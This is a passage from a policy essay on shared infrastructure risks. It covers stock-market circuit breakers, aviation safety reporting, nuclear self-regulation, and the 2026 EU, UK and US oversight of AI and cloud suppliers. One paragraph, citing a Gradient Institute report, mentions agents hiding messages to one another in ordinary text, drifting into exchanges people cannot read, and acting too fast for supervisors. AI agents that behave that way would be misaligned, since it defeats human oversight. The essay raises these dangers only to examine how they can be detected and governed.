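The market-wide halt finally took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges and several large trading firms studied the four days, and their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes much better coordination than in 2010. Each time, the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the limit. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every share in the index had reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

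One link was still manual because CME Group, which runs the futures market, did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff waited to hear about each halt on the call and then manually stopped trading about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts changed hands in those gaps. The delays caused no evident harm, but a minute is twelve times as long as the pause that CME's own computers imposed in 2010.

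The exchanges also rehearse emergencies. In 2019, while preparing a test of how to reopen on the morning after a 20% market fall, they found that their plans differed. They agreed on a common procedure before anyone needed it. This is a rare example of organisations finding a risk that arises between them by comparing plans rather than through an accident.

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Prices did become steadier afterwards, but the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily that month, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is a more independent study of the same four days. It found that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive just after each reopening, but that the halts helped on balance because buyers came back for the hardest-hit shares.

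#### Can a halt bring itself on?

A trader who expects a circuit breaker to halt trading may sell early to avoid being stuck, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as the price nears the limit, making a halt more likely. Their data support the model.

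The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued that prices were not settling at 7%, because the index fell further after each halt, to lows of between 8.0% and 12.2%. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. The group also had little data. Since the new rules began, the index had fallen by 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall by 7%.

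The distance between one limit and the next may matter more than the level of the first.

| | First halt | Next limit | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | About 4.5% | About 7% | Reached the next limit in 24 minutes and closed for the day |
| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached the next limit within minutes and closed for the day, both times |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Never reached the next limit, on any of four days |

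When the limits were two or three points apart, traders returned from the first halt knowing they might soon be unable to sell for the rest of the day. China dropped its system after four days of trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts made the market slower to find its price and added to volatility. Individual Chinese shares also had their own daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits (2020)* found that for a few shares near their upper limit, the pull of that limit grew up to sixfold as the market-wide halt came closer. The sample was small, but the result shows that two safeguards can make each other worse.

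### Shared reports and common rules in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, then handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and sends out warnings, but it cannot order anyone to act. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Because people choose what to report, NASA cannot tell from the reports how common a problem is, but it can learn that two airlines have the same problem.

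The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that bind all its member countries in principle, but a country can declare that it will do things differently, and ICAO cannot fine anyone. Other countries do much of the enforcement. The European Union bans airlines that it considers unsafe, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose supervision it considers too weak. Kunreuther and Heal proposed the same remedy for luggage.

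The system is thorough but slow. After the Überlingen collision, engineers improved the way TCAS reverses its advice when one crew does not follow it. Europe made the new version compulsory for existing airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

Aviation's long-run safety record is very good. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at aviation for lessons about oil, reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. The risk per flight therefore fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 75. Jet engines, radar and better training must account for a good deal of that fall, and nobody has isolated how much came from shared reporting and rules.

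The commission also praised the FAA for letting engineers at manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and supervised it too little.

### Objections to governing together

**Common standards can make organisations all fail in the same way.** On 24 August 2015, all American exchanges relied on the same index, so its stale prices disabled the trading halt for all of them at once. The danger depends on what the standard covers. Airlines need a common rule about whether to obey TCAS or the controller, but they don't need the same engines. It makes sense to standardise what passes between organisations and let them differ internally. Where everyone has to rely on one number, a second organisation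 can also calculate it, as the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended for the S&P 500.

**The central body can itself break down.** In August 2013, a fault in the system that distributes prices for Nasdaq shares stopped trading in all of them for about three hours. This risk is serious for any body that has to act from second to second, but it hardly applies to INPO, which could close for a month without stopping any reactor. Splitting the job among several coordinators also has a drawback, because responsibility can be unclear wherever their areas meet. In 2003, the boundary between MISO and PJM ran between 18 pairs of neighbouring control areas.

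Pooling losses can make operators careless or vigilant, depending on whether they can inspect one another's plants and act on what they find. If 100 reactors shared a loss equally, a careless operator would pay only 1% of the damage it caused. The other 99 would pay the rest, so they would have a strong reason to inspect it. The operator would also have its own reason to be careful, because it would lose its reactor and the others would not pay to replace it.

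**Slack costs money and can delay help.** Québec mostly kept its power in the 2003 blackout because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily. The same links keep Québec from getting instant help when one of its own power stations fails. Some precautions also cost more than they are worth. The region's last comparable blackout was in 1965. If such a blackout costs $4–10 billion and happens every 38 years, preventing it is worth roughly $100–260 million a year, or $2–5 a year for each person affected. Tree trimming and working alarms cost far less than that, but duplicating every major line would cost more. The estimate leaves out deaths and assumes that the next blackout will be no worse.

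### What did the successes share, and what was luck?

Failed arrangements may have had the same features as those that worked, so this section also considers three weaker cases: NERC before 2003, offshore drilling and the chemical industry.

In American offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards and was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the institute's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission considered recommending a body like INPO in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry created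 a safety centre in 2011 and placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

The chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989. Companies hoped it would improve their poor reputation, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). The programme had no outside inspections or real penalties in its early years, and in 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms.

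The chemical companies also had a shared scare, and the oil industry had plenty of expertise, but neither was enough. The clearest difference is that the successful arrangements let somebody outside each company see what it was doing, and were backed by a government that could fine, ground or close those that refused to change. They also covered nearly everyone whose failure could hurt the rest, which is why FirstEnergy's missing signature mattered in 2003, and why the data centres outside NERC's rules mattered in 2026. With so few cases, these conditions are only a reasonable guess.

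Luck also contributed to INPO's success. The accident at Three Mile Island frightened the whole industry but killed nobody. Ellis adds that the utilities had nearly identical technology, no trade secrets to protect and little competition, since each served its own region. They also had a forceful leader in William Lee of Duke Power, who insisted that everyone join. Safety was also profitable, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. Few industries have all these advantages, and Ellis doubts that others can copy INPO.

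The thin lining at Davis-Besse held, although it wasn't designed to. On 24 August 2015, the market-wide halt failed to start, but the largest fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. The grid's record since 2003 may owe something to luck too. If blackouts of that size happen every 38 years on average, the chance of getting from August 2003 to December 2026 without another is about 54%, even if the mandatory standards had no effect. The decline in smaller outages is better evidence that the standards had an effect, because there are enough of them to measure a trend.

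## Who is responsible today for shared risks in AI-driven infrastructure?

The arrangements that worked in nuclear power, electricity and aviation let outsiders see what each company was doing, and governments backed them. Lawmakers have started to do something similar for AI and computing. By December 2026 the European Commission could inspect the most capable AI models and fine their makers, and financial regulators in the EU and the United Kingdom oversaw the technology companies that banks depend on most. The United States had regulators for power, aviation and finance, but no federal body with comparable authority over the AI that those industries share. Nearly all of these powers apply to one company at a time, so they work better against the failure of a supplier that many companies depend on than against misunderstandings between companies.

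### What the EU means by systemic risk

People usually call a risk systemic when it threatens a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. In the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely along the chain of companies that build on the models.

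The Act therefore classifies models, not the connections between them. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can qualify in two ways:

- **By capability.** The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each manage 400 trillion operations a second would need about a month for that.
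- **By designation.** The Commission can add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of what it would consider.

The *EU AI Act* requires the provider, or maker, of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" that may come from the model's development, sale or use.

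Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine the models and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Does this cover risks between the companies that use AI?

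The Act calls a company that uses AI in its own work a deployer. The provider's duty extends to risks from a model's use, and "use" is broad enough that the AI Office could reasonably expect a provider to test what happens when thousands of copies of its model trade in one market, much as Ross and colleagues did in their simulation. A provider may also notice problems across the deployers it supplies that none of them can see. As written, the Act deals fairly well with common-cause failures that start in one very capable model.

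The garage's and insurer's agents subtracted the same excess twice because of a misunderstanding between deployers. That mistake didn't require advanced AI, so the risk was hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. If the agents run on models from different providers, each provider has duties for its own model, but neither has an explicit duty to test the two together.

The models may also be too small to reach the threshold. For example, ten thousand pricing agents could operate in a market, all on models trained with 10²⁴ operations. The Commission could designate a small model because it has many users, but it would still be assessing the model rather than the market.

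Other parts of the Act do place duties on organisations that use AI in infrastructure. The high-risk rules, for example, cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity or water, and are the part of the Act closest to the problems of power grids and water companies. But according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

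The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This does not apply if a power company builds an agent on somebody else's model. One authority may then supervise the model and another the agent, and they would have to share information to understand a failure that involves both.

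### Technology suppliers to European banks

The EU's rules for finance are based on dependence rather than capability. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep registers of their contracts for computing services. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, collected these registers to identify the most important suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

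The law sets four criteria for calling a supplier critical: the effect of its failure on the financial system, the importance of the companies that rely on it, how much they need it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the authorities named 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The other 11 are Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, InterXion, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Oracle and SAP. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, although several sell access to them.

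Under DORA, the authorities can compare the contracts in the banks' registers and see when hundreds of them lead to the same supplier, which individual companies cannot do. Nobody compares the emergency plans of separate hospitals in this way. Even with the registers, contracts with two different AI companies may depend on the same data centre or power supply, and the authorities would discover this only if the registers went far enough down the supply chain.

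Under DORA, the European authorities can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. They can fine it daily if it refuses to cooperate with their enquiries, but they cannot order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the supplier.

The power to make banks stop using a supplier is awkward to use. Forcing every bank off a large cloud service would cause much the same disruption as the failure regulators were trying to prevent. Regulators therefore have to act earlier, by persuading the supplier to fix weaknesses and the banks to prepare an alternative.

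### The United Kingdom's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, usually on the advice of the regulators. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them jointly. These regulators can make rules for the suppliers, gather information from them and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

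The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Five of the nine companies were already on the EU's list, and the British and European authorities have signed an agreement to coordinate.

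The duties include scenario tests, self-assessments, expert reviews and reports in stages during an incident, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The reports go to affected financial firms as well as to regulators. When a failure crosses company boundaries, this could save a bank the time of working out from its own error messages whether the fault was in its systems or its supplier's.

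The regime covers only specified services from each supplier, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. It is sensible to leave this responsibility with banks, because a regulator's oversight of Amazon does not give a bank a way to operate when Amazon fails.

The UK's regime for critical third parties has gaps in its coverage of AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the most important systems it examined at financial firms, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the major AI and cloud providers be designated by the end of the year. None of the nine companies the Treasury had designated by 17 November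 is mainly an AI developer. Google and Microsoft do supply AI models, but the regime covers a bank's use of one only if the model is part of a specified service.

Designation may also be too slow. Parliament created the powers in 2023, the regulators' rules came into force in January 2025, and the first designation followed 18 months later. Much of that time went into setting up the new regime, and the second group followed only four months later. But an AI supplier can become important to banks faster than that, especially if the banks reach it through a cloud service they already use.

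#### No general law for frontier AI

Outside finance, Britain relies largely on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator, and developers choose whether to give it access. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the developer and the institute disagree about safety.

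The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. Most of the gaps concern a single developer and its model. For risks between organisations, compulsory reporting would probably help most, because someone receiving reports from two companies can spot a pattern that neither reported. United Airlines and TWA had no such shared reporting channel in 1974.

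A new law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could restrict the sale of these models at home, but could do much less about a faulty model that foreign suppliers had already built into their own services. The committee is therefore collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can advance during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

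### American regulators and the spaces between them

The United States governs infrastructure one industry at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can enforce standards for the power grid, the FAA can ground aircraft, and financial regulators can act against exchanges. Within its own industry, each has stronger powers than the EU's financial authorities have over a cloud company.

Difficulties start when a risk passes from one industry to another. Data centres, for example, have fallen outside NERC's mandatory standards because they are customers of the electricity industry rather than part of it. A bank, a hospital and a railway may all use the same AI model, but each regulator sees only the part its own industry uses.

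Voluntary frameworks address some of these risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security added a framework for AI in critical infrastructure, with suggested tasks for cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners. These frameworks help organisations that want to be careful, but they don't compel others to act. NERC's standards were also voluntary in 2003, when FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its power lines.

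Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI (2026) applies a framework from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The framework's criteria include whether a disruption would be debilitating for the country, whether existing rules fail to manage risks across the sector, and whether the sector would benefit from more coordination.

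The group wants CISA to be the lead agency, but SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, which could make the choice difficult. Designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure would bring federal resources and give companies and officials a regular place to exchange information. It would do much more to reveal shared risks than to stop them, because it would not by itself let CISA halt a model or disconnect a data centre.

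The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, concentrates on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumps and power lines. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, it made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report focuses on attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. It mainly argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy. That argument also applies to accidents, because a water company that can run its pumps by hand during an attack can also do so after a faulty update.

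### Carnegie's case for acting early

In January 2024, John Pendleton, Ariel Levite and Bob Kolasky of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, warned about how much depends on a handful of cloud companies. They extended the argument to AI in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026), observing that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in during a failure.

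Their agenda is to take established methods for introducing new technology into critical systems and apply them to AI now. They address it to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They think speed matters because operators will find it difficult and extremely expensive to reverse course once AI is deeply embedded in their systems. They add that investment in AI is currently strong enough to cover the cost of making it more resilient.

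AI has been compared to the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison supports acting early on AI, because utilities now have to protect equipment that wasn't designed to be connected.

The argument for acting now depends on how hard a change would be to reverse, so it is strongest for staff and manual fallbacks. PJM's proposed rules would give existing data centres a year to become able to stay connected through brief disturbances, so companies can apparently loosen this kind of coupling after building it. Lost skills are much harder to recover. If a utility no longer employs people who can run its control room without AI, it has to find and train new ones, who need practice on a system that everyone else has stopped operating by hand.

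Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid. This warning is less urgent for forecasting because operators can usually fall back on an older forecast, but that option should be preserved.

### Gaps that nobody is placed to close

In the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues consider who is in a position to act on each risk. They conclude that some risks fall to no existing actor, because neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can fully address them. They don't recommend particular policies.

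No organisation is required to provide many of the missing pieces, even though all would use them. Reid and colleagues single out standards for identifying agents and methods for testing several agents together. They also note that there is little evidence about how such systems fail, and that some oversight methods work only because of how current models happen to behave.

A coalition may not be enough. Suppose a shared testing centre costs €10 million a year and is worth €100,000 a year to each of 1,000 companies. The total benefit is €100 million, but no company would pay for the centre alone. If 200 companies shared the cost, each would pay €50,000 for a benefit of €100,000. But any of them could save that €50,000 by leaving, if the others stayed and the results were public. The centre could keep its results for members, but then the other 800 companies would keep sending untested agents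 to everyone.

The problem is smaller for services that can exclude people who don't pay. A registry that confirms who owns an agent could charge for each registration, and companies might refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Voluntary action could plausibly produce this arrangement, but it is less likely to fund research into rare failures or bring in companies that profit from not taking part.

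Some of the dangers on the institute's list would also be hard for any regulator to detect. Agents might hide messages to one another in ordinary text, or their exchanges might gradually become unreadable to people. They might also act too fast for human supervisors to check. Even a regulator with full legal powers would need tools to detect such behaviour.

### Why AI companies find it hard to cooperate

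#### Trade secrets

Developers treat their training data, model designs and safety test results as proprietary, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. They have a commercial reason to hide what their systems can do and a security reason to hide weaknesses. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to check for themselves, so they rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

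The law can partly overcome companies' reluctance to share information. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, officials must keep the information that providers give them confidential, including trade secrets. A company can then show a regulator information that it would not show a competitor. American nuclear operators have accepted a similar arrangement since 1980.

But confidentiality limits what the regulator can pass on. Suppose the AI Office learned that two companies' agents used incompatible conventions. It would have to warn both companies without revealing either one's design, which is often possible because the warning need only cover the messages the agents exchange. NASA does something similar when it removes names from pilots' reports and shares the lessons.

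Secrecy is harder to overcome between countries. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States has little incentive to accept international limits on its own industry. It suggests that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis. The history of nuclear power and the electricity grid fits that prediction well.

#### Liability

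A company that describes a near miss in writing gives future plaintiffs a document to use against it, while other companies get most of the benefit. If a report saves others €5 million but exposes the company that wrote it to €1 million in legal costs, publishing it is against that company's interest even though the industry as a whole gains. The American reporting system for pilots addresses this by waiving most penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

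It can also be unclear who should pay. Neither the garage nor the insurer broke its own rules when the driver lost €500, and few people would sue two companies over that amount. Hundreds of drivers could share the cost of a case, but they would first have to find out about each other. The Commons committee lists weak liability and redress among the ten gaps it identifies. Stricter liability would give companies more reason both to prevent such errors and to keep quiet about them, so it would need to come with protected or compulsory reporting.

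#### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or limit what they sell. Pendleton and colleagues note that leading AI companies have recently called for slower development of their own most advanced models on safety grounds. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

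The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, because American law generally allows competitors to reach the same view independently and say so publicly.

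Most cooperation on shared failures carries much less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Telling another company that your agents resend unanswered messages every four seconds doesn't affect anybody's prices. A promise to delay a product if a rival does the same is far closer to what the law forbids. The hard cases lie in between, such as an agreement among all developers to release no model until it passes a common test. The agreement would make accidents less likely, but it would also delay products, and if only the largest companies could afford the test, it would keep out competitors.

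In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good argument for that position is that a broad exemption could protect companies that use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. With guidance, regulators could tell companies what they may share and leave the courts free to punish abuse.

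However, the September case shows a weakness in relying on a regulator's guidance. American customers can bring antitrust cases themselves and claim triple damages, and the guidance does not bind them or the courts. It would reassure companies about government action, but their own subscribers could still sue. Companies can avoid much of this problem by sending incident reports to a public body, which can compare them without the competitors having to talk to each other.

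### Who can act on each risk

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Shared risk | Who can act on it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability in one widely used model | The EU's AI Office, which can inspect the model, order changes and fine its provider | Direct authority over most of the companies that connect the model to their own systems |
| The same risk in the United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, with the developer's consent | Power to demand access or halt deployment |
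| Failure of a supplier that many banks share | The three European Supervisory Authorities, and in Britain the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA | A way to stop the supplier without cutting off the banks, and authority over its customers in other industries |
| The same mistake from several companies' models | Each company that uses them, by testing before it relies on them | Other companies' records, which would reveal how often the errors coincide |
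| Data centres leaving the grid together | FERC, NERC and PJM | Mandatory ride-through rules, which are still pending |
| A fault between a network and a contractor's new equipment | The operator that signs the contract, such as the FAA | Its own live view of the contractor's network |
| Misunderstandings between two companies' agents | Each company for its own agent, and a platform if both have joined one | A view inside the other company's agent |
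| Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement | Competition authorities | A clear legal basis for action when the sellers never agreed to anything |
| A cascade through public registries and marketplaces for agents | Each operator for its own service | Authority to halt the whole system, and certainty that the law would protect an operator that tried |
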